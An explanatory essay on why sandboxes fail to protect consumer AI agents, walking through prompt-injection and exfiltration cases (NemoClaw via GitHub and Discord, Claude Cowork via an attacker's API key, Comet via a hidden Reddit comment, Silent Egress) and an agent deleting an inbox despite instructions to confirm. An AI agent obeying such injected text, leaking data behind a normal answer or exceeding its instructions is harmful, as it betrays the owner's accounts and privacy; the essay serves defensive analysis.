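# Why a sandbox is not enough to secure a consumer AI agent: prompt injection, unintended purchases and unwanted disclosure

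## How consumer agents act, and what a sandbox controls

A consumer AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a private person, such as sending mail or buying goods, through that person's own accounts. For example, an agent can find an electricity bill in the user's mailbox and pay it, whereas a chatbot can tell the user that the bill is due on Friday. The term has no settled definition, but *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, gives a workable one: a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for a user.

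OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer, can manage an inbox and a calendar, run programs, browse the web and write in chat apps such as WhatsApp. Krebs on Security (2026) observed that OpenClaw is most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI search company Perplexity, likewise says that agents in general cannot do much without broad access.

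Security engineers' standard practice is to run software they do not fully trust in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, programs and network addresses the software can reach. How much a sandbox protects an agent's owner depends on how the agent acts.

### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call the harness, turns some of that text into actions. The two work in a loop:

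1. The harness assembles one long text, the context. It contains the developer's standing instructions, the owner's request and whatever the agent has saved from earlier sessions.
2. The model continues that text. The continuation may be an answer for the owner, or it may be a tool call, which is a request that software outside the model carry out an action: search the mailbox, open a page, place an order.
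3. The harness executes the tool call with the owner's logins. The mail provider or the shop receives a properly authenticated request, much as if the owner had clicked the button.
4. The result, say the text of five emails, goes into the context, and the model runs again.

The loop ends when the model produces an answer instead of another call. Text from strangers enters at step 4 and stays in the same context as the owner's request. Each call at step 3 runs with the permissions of the login, no matter who wrote the text that led to it.

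Every action passes through the harness, so the harness is also the obvious place to check actions. A permission gate is a rule, enforced by software outside the model, that allows or blocks an action. For example, it can block payments above 100 euros or emails to addresses outside the contact list. Such controls, which Frontier Model Forum calls deterministic, give the same result however persuasive the text in the context is. Training the model to ignore suspicious text, or adding a second model that looks for attacks, is probabilistic and only makes an attack less likely to succeed.

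A confirmation step requires the user to approve a particular action before it happens. The software enforces this requirement, but the quality of the decision depends on how carefully the user reviews the action. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of the permission prompts they saw.

### What a sandbox enforces

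A sandbox is also a deterministic control, but it limits what the agent's code can access without checking whether the agent's actions fit the user's task. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, for example, runs its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, files and running programs. The code can access only the folder on the owner's disk that the owner has selected, and the owner can make that folder read-only. Passwords stay outside the virtual machine, in the real computer's keychain. Network traffic can go only to destinations on an allowlist.

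These limits stop real attacks. UT Austin's course slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* compare four protections against one attack. A coding agent reviews a change proposed by a stranger, and a comment in the change contains an instruction to upload the owner's private login key to an outside server. Restoring the project from a saved checkpoint does not help, because it does not undo the upload. A permission prompt helps if the user reads the command it displays. Even if the model does not notice the attack, a file sandbox stops it from reading the key, and a network sandbox stops it from uploading the key.

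In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prepared task into Claude Code. The task's routine set-up steps included one that sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's defences against outside text did not apply. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic work against such an attack.

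In *Living dangerously with Claude*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) called a sandbox the only credible solution for coding agents. Willison argued that controlling the network is much harder than controlling files, which is easy, but matters more because attackers need a way to send stolen data out.

That seems right for coding agents, because their work consists mostly of files, and a sandbox can hold a copy of them. It transfers badly to consumer agents, which work through the mail provider, the bank and the shop. A sandbox that blocks those services stops the work, so the owner allows access to them. Anthropic acknowledges that a compromised Claude in the virtual machine can reach only the owner's chosen folder "until the user adds connectors", which are links to outside services.

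Keeping the password out of the virtual machine is worthwhile because it protects the password from theft, but the agent's tool calls still reach the mail provider with the owner's authority.

### The Tachyon argument

"Sandboxes Won't Save You From OpenClaw", a post the company Tachyon published in early 2026, is about this gap. It argues that the harms people had reported from OpenClaw came through services that users themselves had connected. The agent used a login it was supposed to have, on a service it was supposed to reach. Since no action crossed an isolation boundary, a stronger boundary would have made no difference.

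Tachyon sells audits of agents, so it benefits when readers conclude that a standard precaution is not enough. But anyone can test the claim against an incident by checking which permission each harmful action used and whether the owner had granted it.

A better reason for caution is that reported harms are a skewed sample. An upload blocked by a network filter rarely becomes a news story, so a list of incidents will always make sandboxes look less useful than they are. OpenClaw has also had conventional security flaws. Li and colleagues cite one, CVE-2026-25253, that let an attacker run code on the owner's machine after a single click, without involving the language model. A sandbox helps in such cases by limiting what the attacker's code can access. Tachyon's argument therefore supports the claim that sandboxes are insufficient, but not that they are useless.

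### Three failure modes

What goes wrong through connected accounts takes three forms, and they call for different defences.

In *redirection*, an outsider's text changes what the agent does. This usually happens through prompt injection, in which the model treats text in a page, message or file as an instruction. The outsider doesn't need access to the owner's accounts and can simply put the text where the agent will read it, for example in an email to the owner.

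In *agent error*, the agent misreads the request, forgets part of it or goes beyond it, with no attacker involved. For example, an OpenClaw agent began deleting its owner's inbox although the owner had told it to "confirm before acting" (owner's words, reposted by Willison, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six government cyber agencies wrote together, lists misinterpretation of human intent as a common risk wherever a task is ambiguous. It also warns of agents that meet a goal as worded but defeat its purpose. In its example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they cause restarts.

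In *misdirected disclosure*, the agent gives true information to someone who should not have it. This is a separate category from error because an agent can complete the requested task perfectly and still reveal too much, which a check for wrong purchases or deleted files will not detect. Redirection can also lead to disclosure when an outsider aims to steal data, but the label here covers only cases in which nobody instructed the agent to leak.

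Anthropic instead sorts the risks by origin, into misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model and attacks from outside. That suits a company deciding where to assign its engineers, but an owner whose agent has just sent their address to a stranger cares more about what the agent did with the account than about where the risk came from.

### Why a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

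Redirection would be a much smaller problem if the model could reliably distinguish the owner's request from a stranger's email. Programmers solved a similar problem in older software. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for data such as a surname, and a vulnerable program passes it to the database, which runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the program's command and the field's contents to the database separately, so the database never interprets the contents as a command.

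Language models have no equivalent. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A database treats commands and values differently by design, whereas a model only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far. Developers do label the parts of the context, marking one stretch as the user's words and another as a tool's output, but the labels are also input to the same prediction.

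Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how closely a model's internal sense of where text comes from matches the text's label. They trained small classifiers on the model's internal activity, using identical passages under different labels so that the classifiers could learn only from the label. Then they placed text that sounded like a user under the label for tool output. In one model, style outweighed the label, and the classifier gave the text an 87.6% probability of being the user's and 9.3% of being a tool's. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

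Whether better training could remove the problem altogether is partly a mathematical question. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it cannot. Suppose a detector has to decide, from the model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether the text came from a trusted source, and that trusted and untrusted text are equally common. The lowest error rate that any detector can achieve is

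P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie. It is 0 when they coincide and 1 when they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, the best possible detector still errs once in a hundred cases. Perfect detection requires no overlap at all.

The overlap is certain for single words, because a word such as "send" starts out as the same list of numbers whether the owner or a stranger wrote it. Deeper in the model, where context has changed those numbers, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap rather than derive it, and much of the conclusion arguably depends on that assumption. The measurements by Ye and colleagues are better evidence that it holds in practice, at least in the models they examined.

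No one can guarantee that an agent will resist every prompt injection, but the failure rate can be very low, and it has fallen. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, made its largest gains in agent safety in resistance to prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 2.0% of cases when the attacker had up to 15 tries, down from 5.5% for the previous model. This is a large practical improvement for an agent's owner, but some attacks still succeed, and someone sending messages to the owner's mailbox is not limited to 15 tries.

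OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that effective attacks now resemble social engineering (the tricks fraudsters use on people) more than blunt commands. One email from 2025, written as ordinary office correspondence about staff records, worked against ChatGPT in half of the tests. To catch such an attack, a filter that scans incoming text has to detect a lie, often without the context that would expose it. OpenAI's answer is to limit what a deceived agent can do, as a company caps the refunds a customer service employee may grant.

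This is consistent with the theorem of Pant and colleagues, which does not apply where a mechanism outside the model decides which tool calls go ahead. A permission gate is such a mechanism if it applies its own rules rather than asking the model whether the action is acceptable.

### The confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

Security researchers were calling this kind of problem a "confused deputy" long before language models. Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler, a program that translates code, on a shared computer at the company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also choose a file for its debugging output. One user chose the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite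 the billing records.

The user had no right to touch that file, and the compiler contained no bug in the usual sense. Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and had no way to specify which one it was using. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate power that someone with less power induces it to misuse. Hardy proposed using capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. A user without a token for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

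An agent with a mail login is a deputy of this sort, and a worse one than the compiler, which could keep track of which file name came from the user. A model has no dependable record of which words came from whom, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to plan for the confusion. The post cites a rule of thumb that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent that has just read a stranger's email would then lose access to the mailbox, because the stranger has none, and few owners would accept that.

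Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offered a test that owners can apply without knowing any theory. An attacker can steal data when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. But a single mail connection provides all three, since the mailbox is private, strangers can write to it, and the agent can send from it.

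The trifecta describes data theft, but a consumer agent can also spend money. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) expands the third property from outward communication to include any change of state, such as a purchase. Under the rule, an agent may combine at most two of the three properties in one session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. Meta says the rule addresses prompt injection but not an agent's own mistakes, so an agent that reads only trusted mail can still buy the wrong thing.

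### A grocery order from a sealed machine

Suppose an agent runs in a flawless virtual machine. Nothing inside the machine can reach the owner's real computer, and its network filter allows connections only to the mail provider and a grocery shop. The agent has a payment card and a mail login, which it needs because the old receipts are in the mailbox. The owner asks it to reorder the usual groceries.

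When the agent works as intended, it searches the mailbox, finds last week's receipt, fills a basket at the shop, pays and reports back. The filter logs connections to the mail provider and the shop, and it logs the same two destinations in each of the failures described below.

One week the search also turns up a message from a stranger, made to look like a notice from the shop, that describes a gift card for a new recipient as part of the household's regular order. The message enters the model's context, and the model treats it as an instruction, adds the gift card and pays with the owner's card. The sandbox allows the agent to read the mail and make purchases because the errand requires both. The stranger doesn't need a connection to the virtual machine, since the shop delivers the gift card.

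An agent can also make unwanted purchases without an attacker. If it reorders groceries from the latest receipt, and that receipt is for a dinner for fourteen, it may buy all of it again. If the shop's page stalls after payment and no confirmation appears, the agent may pay a second time. Li and colleagues count such replayed actions among the failures that need no adversary. The sandbox doesn't block these orders because the agent is connecting to a permitted shop. A single-use card number wouldn't stop the dinner order either, because that order takes only one payment.

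In the third week, the basket and the bill are both correct. The courier sends a message through the shop's site to ask where to leave the bags. The agent, which has read the mailbox, replies that nobody will be home until Sunday and adds the code for the side gate. The information is accurate, the courier asked an ordinary question without giving any instruction, and the reply went to a permitted address. Whether a courier should know that the house is empty depends on what the owner would want, which a list of permitted files and destinations cannot record.

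## Sandboxed agents that leaked data through permitted connections

The grocery agent is invented, but several research teams caused similar leaks in real products in 2026. In the main cases below, the sandbox enforced its rules, and the data left through a connection those rules allowed. The researchers attacked their own test set-ups, so the leaks show that such theft is possible but not how often it happens.

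### OpenClaw's own sandbox

According to OpenClaw's spring 2026 documentation page *Sandboxing*, "Sandboxing is off by default". With the sandbox off, the agent's tools run directly on the owner's computer. The owner can turn it on for every session, or only for sessions outside the main chat, such as group chats.

When OpenClaw's sandbox is on, tools run in a Docker container, which has its own files and processes but shares the core of the computer's operating system. By default, the container has no network connection, and tools get a separate work folder instead of the agent's usual one. OpenClaw also blocks the container from being linked to folders that commonly hold passwords and login keys.

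The agent can't install software packages without a network, so an owner who wants it to do that has to open a connection. The Gateway, the central process that connects OpenClaw to chat apps, stays outside the sandbox either way, so the agent can answer in WhatsApp even when its container is offline.

### NemoClaw: leaks through GitHub and Discord

Nvidia's NemoClaw packages OpenClaw with a sandbox called OpenShell, which limits which files and network connections the agent can use. Its network rules are more specific than an ordinary allowlist's because each one names a destination and the programs that may contact it. By default, two programs for working with GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, may connect to it.

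Pearl (2026), in *Thinking Outside The Box*, tested an early version for the security firm Lasso. In the first test, a user asked OpenClaw to build a cryptocurrency price tracker from a GitHub project that Pearl had prepared. OpenClaw followed the project's installation instructions, which started a bundled script. The script read OpenClaw's configuration file, which contains the owner's OpenClaw credentials and API keys (passwords that programs use to log in to a service). It then submitted the contents to Pearl's project as a proposed change. The sandbox allowed this because a permitted program was contacting a permitted site.

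The script logged in to GitHub with Pearl's key, so the attack did not require the owner to have a GitHub account. OpenClaw had refused to run an earlier version because it recognised the key in the script, and GitHub had cancelled that key. Pearl disguised the next key. OpenClaw still identified the script as malicious, but only after the credentials had leaked.

Unlike in the first test, OpenClaw raised no alarm in the second. A software package contained a script that looked for open connections and found it could reach Discord, a chat service. Every few minutes, the script sent recent lines of the sandbox's command history to Pearl's Discord server. It also added an instruction to SOUL.md, the file that defines how OpenClaw should behave. OpenClaw reads that file in every new session, so the change would persist even if the owner deleted the package.

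Both tests relied mainly on ordinary malicious code, which would also have run if a human developer had installed the same packages. The agent makes the problem worse mainly by choosing and installing packages with little scrutiny. Pearl also made four changes to the set-up beforehand, including installing one of the GitHub programs and enabling the Discord connection. Pearl describes these as gaps in an alpha release, most of which Nvidia has since closed, and as steps a normal user would take. That is plausible, but neither attack, as Pearl ran it, would have worked on that version with its default set-up.

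Nvidia replied that the findings were outside the scope of its vulnerability programme because NemoClaw uses the sandbox "to limit the impact of prompt injection scenarios". Although nobody broke the sandbox, an owner who read that description would reasonably expect it to keep the API keys inside.

By June 2026, NemoClaw made the agent's home folder read-only and OpenClaw's configuration folder unchangeable, according to NVIDIA's *What's the difference between running OpenClaw with the stock OpenShell community sandbox*. These limits make tampering harder, but they would not by themselves stop a leak like the first one, because the script only had to read the file.

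### Claude Cowork: the right address and the wrong account

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Claude Cowork as a research preview, the security firm PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. In its test, a user connected Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents, then uploaded a Word file of the kind people find on online forums. The file contained instructions in text too small and pale to see. When the user asked for an analysis of the folder, Claude followed the hidden instructions and, without ever asking for approval, uploaded a loan estimate with financial figures and partial social security numbers to the attacker's account.

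Cowork's virtual machine blocked connections to almost every outside address, but it had to allow Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use Claude, because Cowork can't function without it. The API also accepts file uploads and stores each file in the account whose key accompanies the request. The hidden text supplied the attacker's key, so the upload sent the loan estimate from the user's folder to the attacker's account on Anthropic's servers.

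PromptArmor ran this attack on Claude Haiku, a smaller model. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5, which resists prompt injection better, leaked customer records by the same route. The researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the weakness in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that, after the January report, Anthropic confirmed it would update the virtual machine and its handling of the API.

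Anthropic later wrote of the case, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The company had thought of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations. It now treats each entry as permission to use every function available at that address, which in this case included uploading files to anyone's account.

Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy, a program that all traffic from the virtual machine to the API must pass through. The proxy accepts only requests that carry the key issued to that Cowork session. It had to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork requests from other customers' requests.

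PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes an attack on a similarly named Microsoft product, which leaked files through emails and Teams messages that the agent could send without the user's approval. Checking for a stranger's key would not have detected this attack, because Copilot Cowork acts with the user's own Microsoft permissions.

### What an allowlist leaves unchecked

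Suppose an agent is preparing a family's tax return and may connect only to the cloud storage service where the family keeps its documents. The agent reads a file written by a stranger and follows its instructions to upload last year's return using the stranger's login. The network filter allows the upload because the storage service is on its list. It does not check the login, which is inside the encrypted request. The storage service accepts the login as valid and saves the return to the stranger's account, as it would for any customer.

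An account check, like the one Anthropic added, would reject that upload because the login isn't the family's. But the stranger could instead get the agent to share the family's own folder with an outside email address. The service and the account would then both be correct, and the transfer would be wrong only because the family didn't want it. If the address were their accountant's, they might have asked for the same action.

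On some services, the login identifies only the sender. When someone proposes a change on GitHub, for example, the project's address determines who receives it. A check on the login would have stopped Pearl's script, which used Pearl's key, but not a script that used the owner's key. Checking the receiving project as well would stop both scripts, but it would also prevent the owner from contributing to other people's projects, which is the purpose of proposed changes.

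Checking the logs afterwards doesn't help much. Anthropic notes that when hidden instructions make an agent leak data through a permitted connection, the log contains only a successful, authorised request.

### Silent Egress: leaks behind a normal answer

The user may not see anything wrong either. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, February 2026), a study from eBay, measured how often an agent leaks a secret while giving its user an ordinary answer.

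The researchers built a test agent around qwen2.5:7b, a small model that ran on their own hardware. Like many assistants, the agent automatically fetched any page the user linked to and put its title, description and text into the context. In every run, the context also held a secret, and the user asked for a summary of a page that contained an instruction to send that secret to the researchers' server. A run counted as a leak if the server received a request, regardless of what the agent told the user.

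The researchers placed the instruction in the page's title, its description, its body or the text of a link. The agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and the instruction was to send the secret whole or in four pieces. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

The agent leaked the secret in 423 of the 480 attack runs (88.1%). It never contacted the server in 120 further runs with harmless pages. Sending the secret whole worked in 238 of 240 runs. Sending it in pieces worked in only 185 of 240, because the longer instructions gave the model more chances to make a mistake.

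The paper's figures on how well splitting hides a secret are unreliable. The paper reports sensitive data in the first request in 26.3% of the split runs, but somewhere in the first three requests in only 15.8%. The second share can't be smaller than the first, because the first request is one of the three.

In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer looked normal. This follows from the agent loop, in which only the final answer is meant for the user. The user gets a decent summary of the page, and a safety filter that checks only the answer is applied to that same summary.

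The 88% figure is a poor guide to current agents because Lan and colleagues chose conditions that favoured the attacker. The model was small and already old by 2026, its standing instructions were minimal, and the secret was directly in its context. They argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably, but the low attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 are evidence against this. The finding about normal-looking answers should apply better to current agents, since it depends more on how agents are built than on how easily the model is fooled.

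The team then tried countermeasures against an attack that had succeeded every time, with 30 runs for each:

| Countermeasure | Runs that leaked |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Standing instruction never to obey web content | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% |
| Instruction and tags together | 56.7% |
| Allowlist of network addresses | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 0% |

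The allowlist blocked every leak, even though the agent still tried to send out the secret in all 30 runs. This is the advantage of a deterministic control. However, the researchers had deliberately given the attacker a server that no sensible list would include. The result therefore confirms, as expected, that an allowlist stops leaks to unlisted addresses, but it doesn't show whether one would stop leaks through GitHub or Anthropic's API. The filter for suspicious addresses also had an easy test, because it looked for words such as "collect" and the attacker's address contained that word.

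Two further filters, which searched outgoing requests for secrets, also reduced leaks to zero, but their results are harder to interpret. The agent attempted a leak in 23.3% of runs with one filter and in none with the other. A filter that acts only after the model has written its request should not change how often the model attempts a leak, so something else probably differed between these runs.

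### Three network settings compared

The strictest network setting is the safest, but many tasks need a connection. The table compares how each setting affects code running inside the sandbox.

| Setting | Leaks it stops | Leaks that remain | Tasks it makes impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network access | Every direct transfer out of the sandbox | Transfers by tools that run outside the sandbox | Installing software, checking a live price, uploading a form |
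| Allowlist | Transfers to unlisted addresses | Transfers to a stranger's account at a listed service | Comparing prices at unfamiliar shops, opening a link from a new contact |
| Allowlist with an account check | Also transfers to a stranger's account | Messages and shared files sent from the owner's account | Also uploading to someone else's account, such as an accountant's |

An agent that sorts photographs or summarises a folder of letters doesn't need a network, so its owner loses nothing by blocking network access, but a shopping agent is useless without it.

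Anthropic's guidance for Cowork says that isolation "doesn't limit what Claude reads or does." *Use Claude Cowork safely* states that the network permissions do not apply to web search, to the tool that fetches web pages, or to connectors, including the one that operates the Chrome browser. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, Anthropic's servers make the connector calls in cloud sessions, outside the sandbox. An owner can therefore deny the code all network access while the agent still sends email through a connector.

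Account checks also take a lot of work to build. Anthropic could write a rule for its own API because it knows exactly how that API identifies an account. A general-purpose agent would need a different rule for every shop, mail provider and storage service, and a proxy that can read the encrypted traffic to each.

In an interview in TechTalks' *Why sandboxing OpenClaw doesn’t stop data exfiltration*, Pearl proposes a check that is closer to the user's intention. Software would track which sensitive files the agent has read and block their contents from being sent to unrecognised servers. In unclear cases, a second model would receive only the user's request and the outgoing data, and assess whether the data fits the request. This model could detect that a price tracker has no reason to publish API keys. But its assessment would be probabilistic, and the tracking rule would have to treat even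 a familiar site such as GitHub as a possible route for a leak.

### What the sandboxes did protect

In the NemoClaw tests, the malicious scripts could take what was inside the sandbox but could not reach the rest of the computer. Pearl told TechTalks that without the sandbox, the first attack would have compromised the whole machine, including its login keys, browser cookies and cloud credentials. In the Cowork test, the attacker got a file from the folder the user had connected, not from elsewhere on the disk. This limit matters a lot to anyone who keeps tax records and saved passwords on the same computer.

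Allowlists also make data theft harder even when they don't prevent it. PromptArmor, in its advice on choosing permitted addresses, notes that theft will probably fail if the agent can't reach a server the attacker controls. An attacker restricted to GitHub needs a GitHub account, which GitHub can close.

Cowork's sandbox has also had gaps in protecting the owner's computer. In July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI showed that Cowork could escape its local virtual machine and read files across a Mac (The Next Web, *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*). Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without a direct fix. Another company, Armadin, bypassed the sandbox and its network limits on Windows. Anthropic did not count this as a security issue because the attacker must already be able to run code on the computer (SiliconANGLE, *Armadin details full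 sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk*, 2026).

PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes a flaw in Microsoft's sandbox that let code contact an attacker's server, which the sandbox should have prevented. The code could keep running after the user pressed stop. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft had mitigated it by 19 August. A vendor can fix such a flaw without taking anything away from the user, but this is rarely possible when data leaks through a connection the task requires.

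Cowork now runs in the cloud by default. On Anthropic's consumer plans, only tasks that users started on their own computers before 6 October 2026 still run locally. In a cloud session, the agent's code runs on Anthropic's servers, and the agent can reach the user's computer only through the desktop app and only in folders the user has connected.

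## Perplexity's Comet and web pages that give an agent orders

The Cowork leak depended on a user uploading a stranger's file. An agent built into a web browser reads strangers' text on almost every page it opens, in comments, reviews and private messages. The browser is often logged in to the user's email, shopping and bank accounts at the same time.

Comet, Perplexity's browser, has a built-in assistant that can read pages and act on them. In July 2025, Artem Chaikin, a security engineer at the rival browser company Brave, found that a web page could take over this assistant. In the demonstration Chaikin and Sahib describe in *Agentic Browser Security*, a user opened a Reddit discussion and clicked Comet's button for summarising the page. One comment, hidden behind a spoiler tag, contained instructions for the assistant. Comet sent part of the page to its model without separating it from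 the user's request, and the model carried out the instructions.

The user did nothing after the first click. The agent read the user's email address from their Perplexity account page, then began a new login with it, which made Perplexity email a one-time password. Because the user was already logged in to Gmail, the agent could open the mailbox and read the password. It then posted the address and password as a reply to the comment, where the attacker could collect them and take over the Perplexity account.

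A one-time password is supposed to prove that the person logging in can read the account owner's mail. The agent could read that mail, so the check succeeded. A network allowlist would not have helped much either, because the user had reason to permit Reddit, Perplexity and Gmail.

Brave was developing a competing assistant, Leo, when it published these findings, so it had a commercial interest in exposing Comet's flaws. But Perplexity acknowledged the vulnerability within two days of the report.

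### Perplexity's patches and its later position

Perplexity released a first fix on 27 July 2025, and Brave found the next day that it was incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that the flaw was gone, and Brave published its account a week later. Later tests showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated this kind of attack, and Brave reported it again.

In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Willison quotes a follow-up in which Brave's team called indirect prompt injection (instructions placed in content the agent reads rather than typed by its user) a "systemic challenge" for all AI browsers. Some of the new attacks hid their text in images. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a retrospective from Brave's side, says that OpenAI adopted several of the team's recommendations in its browser, ChatGPT Atlas.

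Chaikin and Sahib recommended that browsers keep the user's words separate from page content, check each proposed action against the user's request, and ask before sensitive actions such as sending an email. They also recommended isolating agentic browsing from ordinary browsing. Isolation would have been the most dependable defence against the Reddit comment, because an assistant doesn't need access to a mailbox to summarise a discussion, and without that access it could at worst have produced a false summary.

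By March 2026, Perplexity had told the US standards agency NIST that neither screening an agent's input nor training its model "offers reliable standalone protection today". In that submission, Li and colleagues called for a deterministic layer beneath these defenses, with measures such as lists of permitted tools and limits on how often an agent may make payments or delete files.

Li and colleagues also describe a hostile page that gets a browsing agent to read the user's calendar and send the entries to an attacker. The Comet attack worked in much the same way, but with a mailbox instead of a calendar.

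### How browser agents revive old weaknesses

Browsers solved a version of this problem decades ago with the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one site from reading data on another. If someone has a bank open in one tab and an unknown website in another, a script on the unknown website cannot read the bank's data. The browser tells sites apart by their origin, the combination of protocol, host and port in the address.

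The same-origin policy restricts scripts but lets the user carry information between sites. Someone can read a code in Gmail and type it into a Reddit comment, and the browser won't stop them. Li and colleagues note that browser security assumes a person takes such cross-site actions and can judge their risks. A browser agent takes them on the person's behalf, and it can mistake text on a web page for an instruction to do so.

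The security firm Trail of Bits, in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, worked this into a general threat model in January 2026. The model divides an agentic browser into four trust zones, areas between which data should move only under control:

- the chat context, which holds the conversation and the agent's working state
- third-party servers, mainly those that run the language model
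- browsing origins, with each website the user visits counting as a separate zone
- the external network, which includes attackers' sites and documents

Every tool the agent has moves data between zones. Trail of Bits sorts the dangerous movements into four classes.

| Class of violation | Path of the data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | From the external network into the chat context | The agent reads a hostile comment |
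| CTX_IN (context in) | From a browsing origin into the chat context | The agent opens the user's mailbox |
| REV_CTX_IN (reverse context in) | From the chat context into a browsing origin | The agent logs the user in to an account |
| CTX_OUT (context out) | From the chat context to the external network | The agent requests an address that contains private data |

The Comet attack combined at least three of these classes. The comment was an injection, the visits to the account page and Gmail brought private data into the context, and the public reply sent it out. They correspond to the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. The remaining class, REV_CTX_IN, covers harm that doesn't begin with theft. In one of Trail of Bits' tests, a page got the agent to silently log the user in to an account the attacker controlled. Anything the user later typed there, thinking the account was their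 own, would have gone to the attacker.

Two of the revived weaknesses are cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a trusted website to deliver malicious code, and the visitor's browser runs it as though it were the site's own. Websites prevent this by marking visitors' contributions as plain text. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile page makes the browser send a request to another site where the user is logged in. The browser attaches the user's cookies, the small files that prove a login, and the other site accepts the request as genuine.

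Injected text acts like the hostile code in the first attack, but there is no reliable way to mark it as plain text for a language model. The second attack becomes possible again because the agentic browsers that Trail of Bits examined automatically reused the user's cookies for the agent's requests. In one test, a hostile document contained instructions for the agent to fetch personal data from a site where the user was logged in and pass it on.

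Another test took place entirely on Instagram. The researchers sent the user a direct message containing instructions, and when the user asked for a summary of their latest message, the agent collected contact names or snippets of other conversations. If the agent had a tool for using the page, it could send these out through Instagram's chat. No data would then cross between origins, so even an agent that strictly obeyed the same-origin policy could leak data this way. Even so, Trail of Bits' main recommendation is to extend that policy to agents.

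The quickest remedy on Trail of Bits' list is to run the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's cookies. The agent then can't reach private accounts, which removes much of the reason for having a browser agent. Users could log in again inside the separate browser when a task requires it, though this is less convenient. Trail of Bits also found that many agentic browsers ran versions of Chromium, the open-source base of Google Chrome, that were weeks or months behind on security updates. An attacker could combine an injection with an ordinary browser flaw to compromise the whole browser, and a sandbox around the browser would still be useful in that case.

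Trail of Bits did not name the products, because the vendors declined to coordinate the disclosure. It found that the models' training was "not a real obstacle in practice" to prompt injection, though later models resist it much better.

### What training has achieved

Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's and both outrank text that arrives through a tool. Li and colleagues report that newer models follow this hierarchy better, but that most tests of it use harmless conflicts, such as contradictory instructions about capitalization or answer length. A model can pass these tests and still obey a convincing injected request to forward a bank statement.

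Tests that use actual injections are more informative. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of indirect ones. Indirect injections, the kind a browser agent meets in outside content, therefore succeeded at almost 300 times the rate of direct ones.

Such percentages depend heavily on what the agent was doing and how many tries the attacker had. In Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, all 200 attempts to attack the model in a restricted coding environment failed, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with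 them.

Claude Opus 5 did far better five months later, both in Anthropic's browser scenarios and in Gray Swan's broader test. The Decoder reports Gray Swan results of 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5, both slightly higher than for Opus 5. The improvement since February is too large to dismiss, though it can't be measured exactly because the tests were different.

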